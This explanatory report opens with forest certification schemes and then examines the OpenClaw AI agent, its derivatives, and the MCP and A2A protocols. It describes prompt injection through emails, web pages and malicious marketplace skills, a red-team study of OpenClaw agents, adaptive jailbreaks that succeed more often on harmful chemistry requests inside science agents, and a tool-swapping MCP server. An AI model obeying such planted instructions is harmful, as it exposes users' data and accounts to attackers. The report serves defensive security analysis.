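Better rules don't necessarily produce better forests. PROFOR found in 2013 that little field research clearly identified the effects of certification. More studies have appeared since, and Isman reviews those that compare certified forests with similar uncertified ones. Most find no significant effect, though a few find some benefit. They mainly measure tree cover loss, because satellites can detect it, so they would miss improvements in workers' safety or the treatment of local people.

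Companies can also leave a scheme that becomes too strict. In 2014 the FSC changed its standard to require that certified forests preserve at least 80% of their intact forest landscape, meaning large areas still in their natural state. Isman and her co-authors found that Russian logging areas with such landscape then became less likely to obtain or keep a certificate than those without it. They found signs that the change helped conserve intact landscape in the forests that stayed certified, but they found no reduction in tree-cover loss there and couldn't explain the improvement.

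Stricter auditing involves the same trade-off. In Isman's simulations, removing the most lenient auditor reduced participation by almost 6% but raised total quality by 2.5%, even counting the forests that left. Raising the minimum strictness increased total quality until the minimum had risen by about 250%, after which the losses from departing forests outweighed the gains. "Quality" here means the number of violations that auditors would report and managers would have to correct, so it is still an indirect measure of the forest's condition.

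These results suggest that the FSC could have enforced its rules more strictly without losing too many members. Inspections by the body that licenses auditors were associated with about twice as many reported violations, so supervising auditors may achieve more than revising the standard again.

### The schemes today

The FSC and PEFC still operate as separate schemes. Depoorter and Marx (2022), in *Seeing the trees for the forest*, found that the area certified by the FSC grew from 21 million hectares in 2000 to 200 million in 2019. Almost all of the growth came before 2013, at an average of 18% a year. The average then fell to 1.7%, even though more governments had begun to recognise FSC certificates in their laws and purchasing rules. Depoorter and Marx attribute the stagnation partly to competition from other schemes and partly to a lack of government support in some countries.

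In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, both schemes stopped accepting Russian and Belarusian wood as certified. Before then, Russia had one of the largest FSC-certified areas of any country, so totals from that time overstate the FSC's present reach.

Certification was meant to address tropical deforestation, the concern that led to the failed talks in Rio, but most FSC-certified forest is still in the north. In 2019, low-income and lower-middle-income countries had barely 4% of the FSC-certified area. Forest managers there often lack the money and expertise to comply, and many would have to change their practices more than managers in rich countries, where the law already imposes much of what the FSC requires.

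## OpenClaw and its derivatives: forks of an AI agent

Most people who install an AI agent can't judge its security, just as shoppers can't judge how a forest is managed by looking at a table. An agent is a program that lets a language model act as well as write. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as ones for reading files, running commands or sending messages. The model replies with the name of a tool, the program runs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done.

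OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) describes a user whose brother asks which iPad the user bought for their father. The agent can search the user's email for the receipt and send the brother the answer. It can do this only because it can read private mail and write to other people in the user's name.

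Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released the first version of OpenClaw in November 2025 as a weekend project. It suddenly became popular at the end of January 2026. By late April, more than 360,000 GitHub users had given it a star, a kind of public bookmark (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026, *ASTELD*), more than for any other software project on the site.

### Security problems in early 2026

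*Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), by Singapore's media and communications regulator, IMDA, describes the basic problem. Unless the user turns on sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the computer, OpenClaw can open any file that the user can, including the stored keys to the user's other accounts. Strangers can also influence it by putting instructions in an email or web page, because a language model can't reliably tell these from its user's instructions. A chatbot that follows a stranger's instructions gives a bad answer, but an agent may delete files or send private data to an attacker.

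Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (February 2026) advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work or personal computer. It recommends that organisations wanting to try the agent use a separate machine with dedicated accounts and no sensitive data.

OpenClaw also had ordinary programming mistakes. One serious flaw let a malicious web page take control of a user's agent. OpenClaw's developers patched it in late January, a few days before the flaw became public, and the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* mentions no confirmed widespread attacks. By late April, one public database listed more than 400 OpenClaw vulnerabilities, over ten of them critical.

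Steinberger thinks such numbers make the program look worse than it is. He wrote on the OpenClaw blog that the project had received 1,309 security reports on GitHub between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 submitted as critical. He complained that many reports described nothing more than an agent running commands.

He has a point, but the maintainers judge which complaints are valid by their own description of what OpenClaw should do, and others don't accept all of it. In a shared Slack channel, OpenClaw may obey anyone who posts, which IMDA lists as a gap in access control. Steinberger replies to such complaints that OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that people who share an agent also share its access. A user who didn't know that rule faces the same outcome whether or not the maintainers consider the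 complaint valid.

### Malicious add-ons

Users can extend OpenClaw with "skills", packages of instructions and code that let it do new tasks. Most come from ClawHub, a public marketplace. In early 2026, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there, including criminals. In early February, the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, about 12%. Investigators later raised the total to 1,184. Some posed as useful tools and stole passwords or cryptocurrency.

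Skills are hard to screen because a malicious one may contain no malicious code, only ordinary sentences that the model follows. A conventional virus scanner will probably find nothing wrong with them. ClawHub's maintainers introduced automatic screening anyway. In about a month of spring 2026 they closed more than 700 moderation cases, of which about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills had been wrongly flagged. The screening also missed some malicious skills. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more of them, including two that stole data from Macs.

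Li and colleagues conclude that the marketplace is getting more dangerous, partly because a later assessment found hidden instructions to the model in 36% of skills. They acknowledge that it used broader criteria than the early scans. A second scan for malicious skills in February found 824 among about 10,700 skills, or 8%. By that narrower measure, the number of malicious skills rose but their share of the marketplace fell.

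### More than 50 derivatives in three months

Developers reacted quickly. Li and colleagues, whose study appeared in August 2026, count more than 50 forks, rewrites and imitations within three months of OpenClaw's breakthrough. ASTELD is their scheme for comparing agents by six properties: architecture, security, tools, execution, level of autonomy and deployment. For security it has four grades:

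- **S1:** no protection beyond what the operating system provides.
- **S2:** protections added in reaction to problems, such as patches, approval prompts and lists of permitted commands.
- **S3:** protections built into the agent, such as separate permissions for each tool and isolated execution of code.
- **S4:** the controls that large companies expect, such as staff roles, single sign-on and audit logs.

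An agent gets the grade that fits its default or most typical use, which is sensible because many protections are optional. OpenClaw gets S2. The table below covers eight of the 11 derivatives that the study lists individually.

| Project | What its developers did | Security grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nanobot | compact rewrite in Python | no change given |
| ZeroClaw | rewrite in Rust | S2 to S3 |
| PicoClaw | version in Go for small devices | no change given |
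| NanoClaw | much smaller and simpler version | no change given |
| TrustClaw | safer access to accounts, sandbox | S2 to S3 |
| ClawPro (Tencent) | version for companies | S2 to S4 |
| Moltworker (Cloudflare) | runs in Cloudflare's sandbox | no change given |
| Dr. Claw | workflows for researchers | no change given |

The other three, QClaw, MaxClaw and Kimi Claw, adapt OpenClaw to Chinese apps and language models, also without changing its security grade. So three of the 11 moved up in grade and none moved down, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. One possible explanation is that OpenClaw was already so easy to use and so permissive that a newcomer could hardly attract users by being more permissive.

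The evidence for the three promotions is thin, however. ZeroClaw earned its S3 for memory safety because it is written in Rust, which prevents errors like the one behind Heartbleed. But the definition of S3 doesn't include memory safety, and OpenClaw's language, TypeScript, already prevents most such errors. The study marks TrustClaw and ClawPro as closed-source, so their grades rest on documentation and feature lists that outsiders can't check against the code.

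NanoClaw runs each agent in isolation, as the definition of S3 suggests, but Li and colleagues did not promote it. They gave Hermes, a separate agent, an S3 partly for the same technique. Another grader could therefore easily have awarded more or fewer promotions, and the study did not test whether independent graders would agree.

Li and colleagues also argue that derivatives mostly changed security, execution and deployment, where OpenClaw was most limited. Their list doesn't show this pattern, since three projects changed their security category, three their architecture, two their execution and one its deployment. It may hold among the 40 or so projects they don't list, but readers can't check.

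### Why the marketplace survived

The marketplace had caused some of OpenClaw's worst trouble, but none of the derivatives replaced it with another way of adding tools. Li and colleagues infer that developers didn't see it as the main problem. Compatibility is at least as good an explanation, because ClawHub had more than 40,000 skills by April and a derivative without them would have been much less useful at launch.

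An agent's developer may have to give up compatibility to add a protection, whereas operators of enterprise TLS could drop a protection and still connect to everyone. A skill that consists of plain instructions, even a malicious one, may work in a rewrite that shares no code with OpenClaw.

The finding is weaker than it sounds, though, because the study's marketplace category covers both open and curated marketplaces. A derivative whose developers inspected every skill would stay in the same category as OpenClaw. Switching to the main alternative, the Model Context Protocol (a common way to connect agents to tools), wouldn't guarantee that the tools were trustworthy either. It would be more useful to know who may publish skills for each derivative and who checks them, which the study doesn't report.

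### Two ways to contain an agent

NanoClaw and NVIDIA's NemoClaw take very different approaches to making OpenClaw safer. NanoClaw's developers started over with about 700 lines of code, by the study's count. A programmer could read that in an afternoon, but anyone who relies on it must also trust the libraries and model it uses.

Each NanoClaw agent runs in its own container, a closed-off environment that includes only the folders its user chooses to share. Suppose a user has one agent for her calendar and another for her accounts. If a malicious email tricks the calendar agent, the attacker may learn about her appointments but can't get into her accounts. With OpenClaw's default settings, either agent could have opened both the calendar and the accounts.

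Containers share the operating system's kernel with the rest of the computer, and attackers sometimes break out of them. IMDA therefore recommends adding other safeguards, such as restricting which internet addresses the agent can contact. With unrestricted internet access, the calendar agent could send the appointments to a stranger even from inside a perfect container.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw leaves OpenClaw largely unchanged and puts an isolating layer around it. The layer controls what the agent can reach, so the limits still apply if the agent goes wrong. IMDA names NemoClaw as a more secure version of OpenClaw and justifies this kind of design on the grounds that an agent that can switch off its own safeguards isn't contained. Cloudflare's Moltworker works in a similar way. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes how it runs OpenClaw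 in a virtual machine that disappears when the task ends.

The two approaches also differ in upkeep. OpenClaw's developers published 106 releases in the 230 days before version 2.0. A team that altered OpenClaw's code would have to refit its changes constantly, as Brave would have had to do with Chromium. The makers of an outer layer can mostly adopt each new version without reworking the layer, because it doesn't depend on every detail of OpenClaw's code. They also inherit OpenClaw's new bugs, but the layer should limit the damage. NanoClaw's developers avoid both the refitting and the inherited bugs, but they have to find and fix their own bugs.

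Neither approach protects much against misuse of access the user has deliberately granted. An agent that answers email needs access to the mailbox, and a container or an outer layer can't easily distinguish a message the user wanted from one an attacker suggested.

### Rewrites, stars and borrowed statistics

OpenClaw's best-known "forks" are mostly rewrites. The four most popular, Nanobot, ZeroClaw, PicoClaw and NanoClaw, imitate its design in four programming languages. Unlike LibreSSL, they didn't start from the original's code. A rewrite avoids mistakes in the old code but can introduce new ones.

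Few people may be looking for flaws in OpenClaw's derivatives. Nearly every security researcher interested in agents examined OpenClaw itself, and Steinberger described each vulnerability found in it as a career trophy. A derivative with few known flaws may simply have had less attention, as the early figures for LibreSSL and BoringSSL showed.

Popularity is also hard to measure. By late April the four rewrites together had about 124,500 GitHub stars, roughly a third as many as OpenClaw. Giving a star takes one click and doesn't mean that anyone installed the program. NanoClaw also had 12,600 copies on GitHub, nearly one for every two stars. Perhaps many users adapt the small program to their own needs. If so, each of them must fetch later security fixes, and the study by Zhu and colleagues found that owners of copied projects are slow to do so.

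Several of the study's usage figures come from vendors' statistics pages, and they aren't always consistent. The study gives about 500,000 as both the number of running OpenClaw installations and the number exposed to the internet, which would mean that almost none were private. It also reports that OpenClaw had no customers among the 500 largest US companies, while Steinberger writes that companies run it in production. Both could be true, since companies can use free software without being customers.

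The absence of weaker variants from the list is not very reassuring either. Li and colleagues chose prominent projects and graded them mainly by what their developers had published. The developer of a stripped-down agent may omit approval prompts to save work and never mention it. A variant that advertised fewer restrictions might also stay too small or too disreputable for such a list.

### Users who choose "allow always"

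OpenClaw users can weaken its safeguards without forking it. The program is designed to ask for approval before certain actions, such as deleting files. If the user chooses "allow always", it performs every later action of that type without asking. Someone who chooses this while clearing out old downloads also allows the program to delete tax records the following year without checking again.

Li and colleagues cite Microsoft for the claim that most users choose this setting, but Microsoft only warns about permanently approved tools and gives no figure for how many users approve them. The claim is still plausible. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval while they work. A single programming task can produce dozens of requests, and people stop reading them. Earlier research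 on browsers found that users clicked through more than 90% of some security warnings.

Permanent approvals also accumulate. Wang and colleagues point out that each one expands the agent's permissions, and that none of the products has a systematic way to reduce them again. Approval prompts are a protection that buyers may dislike, but the supplier can win sales without dropping them if it keeps them in the official version and lets each user turn them off.

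Approval prompts are a fragile basis for comparing agents. Researchers found four flaws in OpenClaw that could make the command on the screen differ from the command that ran, so even a user who reads each prompt may be misled. Isolation is more reliable, because choosing "allow always" doesn't add accounts that a calendar agent's container leaves out.

User settings can also distort research. In *Agents of Chaos*, a widely read paper, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger complained that the researchers had disabled the guardrails and given the agents broad access. They later added a short acknowledgement. The experiment was a poor test of the default settings, but it may have been a fair test of how some people run the program.

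### OpenClaw's own improvements

While rivals advertised safer versions of OpenClaw, its developers were making the original safer too. On the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger describes moving functions out of the core program into optional plug-ins, which reduces the code an attacker can reach. A second employee now shares the work of approving releases, and automatic tests run on every proposed change. The developers also reduced the number of places, such as logs, where passwords and keys could end up. Some of these changes took features away from ordinary users.

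In September 2026 the project announced the results of an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the auditors confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity and none critical, and the developers fixed all that needed action. One lesson was that an agent may keep using a permission during a long task after its user has withdrawn it.

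The defaults improved less. Version 2.0, released on 30 August with work from 933 contributors, mainly made OpenClaw easier to set up and use. It added a sandbox for untrusted code, but the sandbox is off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. The new store for passwords and keys doesn't encrypt them on disk.

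*The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that version 2.0 also lets several people work with one agent in shared cloud sessions. Steinberger had earlier told critics that OpenClaw was meant for one trusted person per agent. By that reasoning, everyone in a shared session now has to be trustworthy.

OpenClaw and its stricter derivatives may now differ mainly in how much their safety depends on the user, rather than in which protections exist. A careful user can make OpenClaw fairly safe, but NanoClaw is safer for a careless user because isolation is part of its basic design.

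Competition from derivatives probably did not cause OpenClaw's improvements. Steinberger mostly credits the flood of reports and the companies that helped. Heartbleed similarly brought scrutiny and money to OpenSSL. NVIDIA contributed to OpenClaw's security while it was building NemoClaw, and Tencent, which sells ClawPro, pays full-time maintainers to work on OpenClaw. Both companies have reason to improve the shared code because their products depend on it.

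OpenAI hired Steinberger in February 2026 and supports OpenClaw with free use of its models and a tool for finding security flaws. He says the company has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent under a foundation. OpenClaw's permissive licence would let others continue the project without OpenAI, but they would need maintainers and money, as Valkey's founders did.

### The same model in different software

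The derivatives leave it to the companies that make language models to train those models to refuse harmful requests. A developer might assume that a model will refuse just as reliably in any agent. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, October 2026) tested this with chemistry requests, comparing each of four OpenAI models alone with the same model in five agent programs for scientists.

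The researchers used 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more harmful. In the simplest test, they submitted each request three times as written and counted the attack as successful if at least one answer gave real help. They also tried two kinds of rewording and an automated attack that kept adapting the request to the model's earlier answers. The table shows how many percentage points the attack success rate changed when they added the agent program.

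| Agent program | GPT-5.2, plain requests | GPT-6-Luna, plain requests | GPT-5.5, adaptive attack | GPT-6-Luna, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | −2 | +58 | +22 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | 0 | +58 | +24 |
| Biomni | +22 | 0 | +54 | +26 |
| STELLA | 0 | −2 | +52 | +28 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | 0 | +36 | +6 |

GPT-5.2 gave harmful help with one of the 50 plain requests (2%) on its own, 36 (72%) inside DrugAgent, and one inside STELLA. The newer GPT-6-Luna helped with no more plain requests inside any of the five programs than it did on its own, so better models may reduce the problem. But the adaptive attack, which succeeded 2% of the time against GPT-6-Luna alone, succeeded more often inside all five programs.

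The software sometimes made a model safer. The adaptive attack worked on 56% of requests when GPT-5.2 ran alone and on 36% when it ran inside CACTUS. A change of two points is one request out of 50, so the small differences in the table mean little, though the large ones are hard to dismiss.

Lee and colleagues don't know whether the changes came from the programs' instructions to the model, their tools, or the repeated calls. GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own, and no chemists checked whether the harmful advice would have worked. Some programs may also have scored low because they broke down before they could answer, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a program was safe.

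None of the five programs is a derivative of OpenClaw, so the size of the effect in derivatives is unknown. But the developers of a derivative change the same things, and they could weaken a model's refusals without changing the model or noticing the effect. A container wouldn't help, because it limits what an agent can reach but doesn't affect what it will explain. The only way to find out is to test each combination of model and software, and to repeat the test when either changes. Developers can also alter the model itself if its maker has published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Toh and Jain (2026) argue in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation of the original doesn't carry over to modified copies.

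## Agent protocols and security guidance: MCP, A2A and the bodies around them

An AI agent is useful mainly because it can reach other programs, such as a calendar, an online shop or another company's agent. Two open protocols define the messages these programs exchange. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects agents to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other. Competing companies have adopted MCP quickly, but they have agreed much less on how to protect the people whose agents use it.

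### One request from start to finish

Suppose Ana asks a travel assistant whether she needs a coat in New York today. The assistant can use an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents, which belongs to a weather service. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather request as its example, and it works like this:

1. The assistant's software asks the server which tools it has. The server returns one tool, get_weather, with a short description and a note that it needs a location.
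2. The software passes this list to the language model together with Ana's question.
3. The model chooses get_weather and fills in "New York".
4. The software may ask Ana to approve the call.
5. The software sends the tool's name and the location to the server.
6. The server replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy.
7. The software gives this reply to the model, which tells Ana to leave the coat at home.

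If Ana then wants a hotel room, the assistant might hand the job to a hotel chain's own agent through A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) explains that each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what the agent can do and how to reach it. The assistant reads the card, sends the booking as a task and gets the result back. The hotel's agent may use its own MCP tools to find a room, but Ana's assistant doesn't need any information about them. Huawei already uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with agents inside other companies' apps.

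### What MCP requires and what it only recommends

The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, uses the IETF's convention for capitalised words. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason, and OPTIONAL leaves the choice to the developer.

| Protection | Who has to provide it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person refuse any tool call | app | recommended |
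| Ask before sensitive operations | app | recommended |
| Show the user what data a call will send | app | recommended |
| Log the use of tools | app | recommended |
| Distrust an unknown server's notes on how its tools behave | app | compulsory |
| Check inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, clean up outputs | server | compulsory |
| Support authorisation, such as a login | app and server | optional |

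The overview of the previous version, Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), made user consent sound compulsory, but the wording wasn't binding. It states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with "must" in lower case, and the same page gives the word binding force only in capitals. The maintainers also acknowledged that MCP can't enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

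It can't enforce them because the weather server receives the same message whether or not Ana clicked "approve". An app's developer loses no compatibility by leaving out the approval step, so c is zero in the earlier rule for when a supplier drops a protection. The developer also doesn't need to fork MCP, since an app that never asks for approval can still follow the specification.

There are good reasons not to require approval for every call. A program that checks a warehouse's stock at night runs when nobody is there to approve its calls, and users soon stop reading frequent prompts. A user would also gain little from approving a request for a weather forecast. It is harder to see why the maintainers didn't require approval for a narrower group of actions, such as payments and deletions. They may have thought nobody could define the group well enough for a binding rule.

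The compulsory rules for servers are also vague. The tools specification requires servers to have "proper access controls" but doesn't define "proper", so two engineers could easily disagree about whether a given server complies.

### The rules for logging in became stricter

MCP is much more exact about authorisation, which is how Ana gives an agent access to her accounts. Suppose her assistant tries to read her calendar. The calendar's server refuses the request and directs the assistant to a login service. Ana logs in through her browser and approves the access. The login service then gives the assistant a token, a string of characters that the assistant attaches to every later request.

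Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this procedure optional. It advises web-based servers that have a login to follow it, but doesn't require them to. If developers do follow it, the assistant must state which server a token is for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other server. A dishonest weather server that receives one of Ana's tokens therefore can't use it to open her calendar.

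The July 2026 version closed another gap, in which an app that works with several login services could be tricked into sending an honest service's login code to a malicious one. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, explain that login services should now include their identity in each response, and that apps must check it before using the code. An app may still skip the check if the service has never announced that it includes its identity. The maintainers expect to make the identity compulsory in a later version, which gives login services time to add it but leaves their users exposed until then.

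MCP's maintainers have tightened these authentication rules four times, and older servers may not have kept up (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes a policy that requires the maintainers to keep an outdated feature for at least twelve months after they mark it for removal. An older method that apps use to register with login services is now marked for removal but still works. OpenSSL's developers kept old protocols for much longer.

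Agreement on message formats has brought some agreement on safeguards, but mainly on those that are themselves messages. If an app and a login service follow different rules, the login fails and somebody has to fix it. But an app can leave out an approval prompt or a log without anything failing, because those exist only inside one company's product.

### What scans of MCP servers found

Forkast reports two scans of servers in use. The security company Trend Micro found 492 servers that anyone on the internet could reach without logging in and that used no encryption. Together they offered 1,402 tools. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 servers and judged 36.7% of them, or about 2,600, potentially vulnerable to server-side request forgery. In this attack, someone gives a tool an address that only the server can reach, such as a page on a company's internal network, and the tool fetches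 it for them.

Both scans predate the July 2026 specification, and without a total for comparison, we can't tell what share of all MCP servers the 492 represent. Their operators may not all have broken the rules, since authorisation is optional and a server that only forecasts the weather has little to protect. BlueRock's result suggests more widespread violations, because servers must check their inputs and a proper check would normally prevent this attack. But automated scans also flag flaws that nobody could exploit in practice.

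Neither company measured whether users were asked before a tool ran. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' comparison of agent products, which found that about 71% ask for approval while they work. BlueRock's scan left about 63% of servers unflagged. The two figures cover different products and protections, so they are only loosely comparable, but they provide no evidence that developers obey compulsory rules more often when nobody checks.

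The July 2026 version also gives server developers more ways to make mistakes. The maintainers removed sessions, which let a server remember a client between requests, because large services need to spread requests over many machines. Suppose Ana's assistant fills a basket at an online shop. The server now returns a reference, such as bsk_a1b2c3, and the assistant includes it in each later request. If the shop's developer numbers the baskets in order and forgets to check who is asking, another customer's agent could open Ana's basket by guessing its number.

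MCP's guidance on this mistake recommends that servers check the caller's permission every time and use references that are hard to guess, but it isn't binding. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the new version as shifting critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

### Why competitors adopted the same protocols

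MCP saves a lot of duplicated work. Six AI apps that each use the same 100 services would otherwise need up to 600 separate connections, but with MCP each of the 106 programs has to support the protocol only once.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported that by December 2025 there were more than 10,000 published MCP servers, and that Anthropic's competitors had added MCP to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. By July 2026, Soria Parra and Delimarsky counted almost half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP development kits. Automated systems account for many such downloads, as with Valkey, but no rival way of connecting agents to tools seems to be nearly as widely used.

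In Simcoe and Watson's terms, c was large because other AI companies had much to gain from access to thousands of existing tools, and b was small because few had spent years on a protocol of their own. The same was true of A2A. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025, four months after Google launched A2A. Neither company had many customers who would have had to switch. By contrast, the makers of 56K modems reached agreement only after they had sold incompatible products to the public.

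Anthropic and Google also gave up formal ownership of their protocols early. Google launched A2A with other companies' support, and the Linux Foundation took it over in June 2025 (Linux Foundation, 2025). In December 2025 the Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation with three projects: Anthropic's MCP, an agent called goose from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents. A2A joined MCP in the new foundation on 17 August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

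The foundation also took in two gateways, agentgateway and Agent Router, which direct traffic between agents, models and tools. On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced four more projects, which brought the total to ten:

- **Agent Skills**, from Anthropic, is a format for add-ons like the "skills" in OpenClaw's marketplace.
- **Open Responses**, from OpenAI, lets an app send the same request to different companies' models.
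- **OpenEnv**, from Hugging Face, is for building environments in which to train agents.
- **OpenSandbox**, from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs agents' code in isolation.

These ten projects mostly do different jobs, so bringing them together doesn't turn rival versions into one. The spread of MCP and the merger of IBM's protocol are much better examples of convergence.

A2A's position is also weaker than MCP's. The foundation lists more than 150 supporting organisations, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found that only five of 22 AI firms used it. Rijo's count covers few firms, but it is probably the better measure of use because a company can sign on as a supporter with almost no effort.

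Adopters of the same protocol can also end up with incompatible versions of it. A2A 1.0, the first stable version, came out in March 2026 and changed how programs write their messages. An agent that used to report its status as "working" now reports "TASK_STATE_WORKING", according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*. A program that recognises only the old word may misread a newer agent's progress, so companies have to update both ends or support both versions for a while.

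### Payments, discovery and identity

Companies have not settled on a single protocol for shopping. The Agentic AI Foundation lists UCP, AP2 and x402 alongside A2A, and argues that they handle different parts of a purchase and don't replace one another. Google and PayPal, for example, use A2A for the conversation between a shopper's agent and a merchant's, and AP2 to authorise the payment. But Google's UCP competes directly with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, because both let an agent find a product and complete the checkout. These companies may have a larger b here than they had with MCP, because whoever designs the checkout can influence which merchants and payment services agents use.

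Several competing schemes also exist for discovery (finding a suitable agent or tool), including AI Catalog, AGNTCY, ARD and methods built on DNS, the internet's address system. This competition may do little harm because the Agentic AI Foundation expects each system to return the same A2A agent card. An assistant could then search several directories and read all the results in the same way.

Identity is the more serious gap. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, said in an interview that none of its ten projects yet covers agent identity or attestation (Smith (2026), in *AAIF Hits 10 Projects*). Identity means knowing which agent made a request and on whose behalf. Attestation means proving what software the agent is running, much as a GrapheneOS phone can prove which operating system it has.

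Suppose a bank receives a request to move money from Ana's account. A valid token shows that Ana once approved the app making the request. It doesn't show whether someone has since altered the app, or whether the request came from Ana or from a malicious email her agent read. A2A 1.0 added signed agent cards, which let others verify who published a card, but an honest publisher's agent can still be easy to trick.

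### Who controls MCP and A2A

The Agentic AI Foundation had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation (2026)). Their influence varies widely. Foundations of this kind raise much of their money from top-tier members, who usually each get a seat on the governing board. At launch, the top tier was Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The board's chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon.

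The board deals with money, members and new projects, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions. Anyone may propose a change to MCP, but a maintainer must sponsor it. Anthropic has kept much of its technical influence over MCP since giving it away. David Soria Parra, who helped create MCP at Anthropic and still works there, is one of its two lead maintainers.

Other people can earn a share of that influence. The team that prepares Model Context Protocol releases recently added a member who had worked on the protocol's feature for long-running tasks and helped lead a working group. Surtani describes this as the normal path, with people who contribute more having a better chance of becoming maintainers. Open Responses began as OpenAI's own interface, which raises the worry that it will favour OpenAI. Surtani similarly responds that competitors can join the project and help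 shape it.

This protects competitors better than users. Unlike most consumer groups, a large company can pay engineers to work on a protocol for years. When Smith asked what the four companies had given up by donating their projects, Surtani mainly replied that they already trusted this kind of foundation. The companies burdened by approval prompts and logs are well represented among the people who decide whether to require them.

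Rivals keep building on MCP, which suggests that no single company has captured it. Joint control by the largest suppliers is a more realistic concern, as it was when four browser makers took over HTML. Wells Fargo, Royal Bank of Canada and Visa have joined the foundation and may counterbalance those suppliers, because they would suffer directly if agents made unauthorised payments.

### What a fork of MCP would need

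Anyone can legally copy and change MCP's specification because, unlike the IETF's texts, it has an open-source licence. A fork would probably need a new name, since the Linux Foundation protects its projects' trademarks.

The greater obstacle is that a fork needs apps that support it. A developer who publishes a tool for a fork can't offer it to users of ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude unless OpenAI, Google and Anthropic add support for the fork to their apps. Those companies could easily start a fork, while a group of independent developers would be like someone publishing a new version of HTML without a browser. The right to fork therefore restrains Anthropic more than it restrains the large companies as a group.

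A company can add protection without forking MCP. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a layer between agents and MCP servers. Among other things, it signs messages, limits how often an agent can call a tool, and detects changes in a tool's definition. Detecting changes is useful because a malicious server might offer a harmless calculator until a company approves it, then start asking for a password as an extra input.

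MCP's July 2026 version makes such layers easier to build. Each request sent over the web now names the tool in a header, which sits outside the main message. An employer's gateway can therefore block every call to a tool named delete_file by reading only the header. MCP doesn't require this safeguard, but it makes it easier to enforce. NVIDIA's NemoClaw takes a similar approach with OpenClaw.

Extensions are another alternative to forking. MCP's maintainers publish optional additions to the core protocol, including one that lets an employer decide centrally which servers its staff can use. An extension can add protection for those who want it without breaking other software, but it can also divide users according to whether their apps support it. For example, Ana's employer may protect her work agent with rules that her home agent lacks.

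### Guidance from NIST and the SAFE proposal

Public bodies have begun to write security guidance for agents. NIST, the US standards agency, launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols, and promote research on agent security and identity. In the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how companies could identify agents and limit what they may do, a problem close to the gap Surtani described.

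The concept paper asked for comments and set no requirements. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary for private companies, although it can become binding when government agencies and large firms write it into their contracts. NIST's involvement doesn't guarantee a stricter result, as its guide to fixed keys in TLS 1.3 showed.

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance published a proposal called SAFE. News reports describe its content differently, so it is too early to count it as a set of safeguards that companies have agreed on. Anyone comparing products against it would first have to establish what it includes.

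### Kubernetes: a test and a name

Guidance is more likely to change products if somebody checks them. The best-known example among the Linux Foundation's projects is Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many computers. Google released it in 2014, and Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat and dozens of other companies now sell their own versions. Each is free to change the code, so Kubernetes could have fragmented badly.

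In 2017 the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the steward of Kubernetes, introduced a conformance programme. A supplier runs a published set of tests on its product and posts the results, and anyone can repeat the tests. If the product passes, the supplier may market it as Certified Kubernetes. To keep the certificate, the supplier has to pass again with a newer version at least once a year. The code is free for everyone, but the foundation controls the name, and customers look for that name because they want to be able to move their programs to another supplier.

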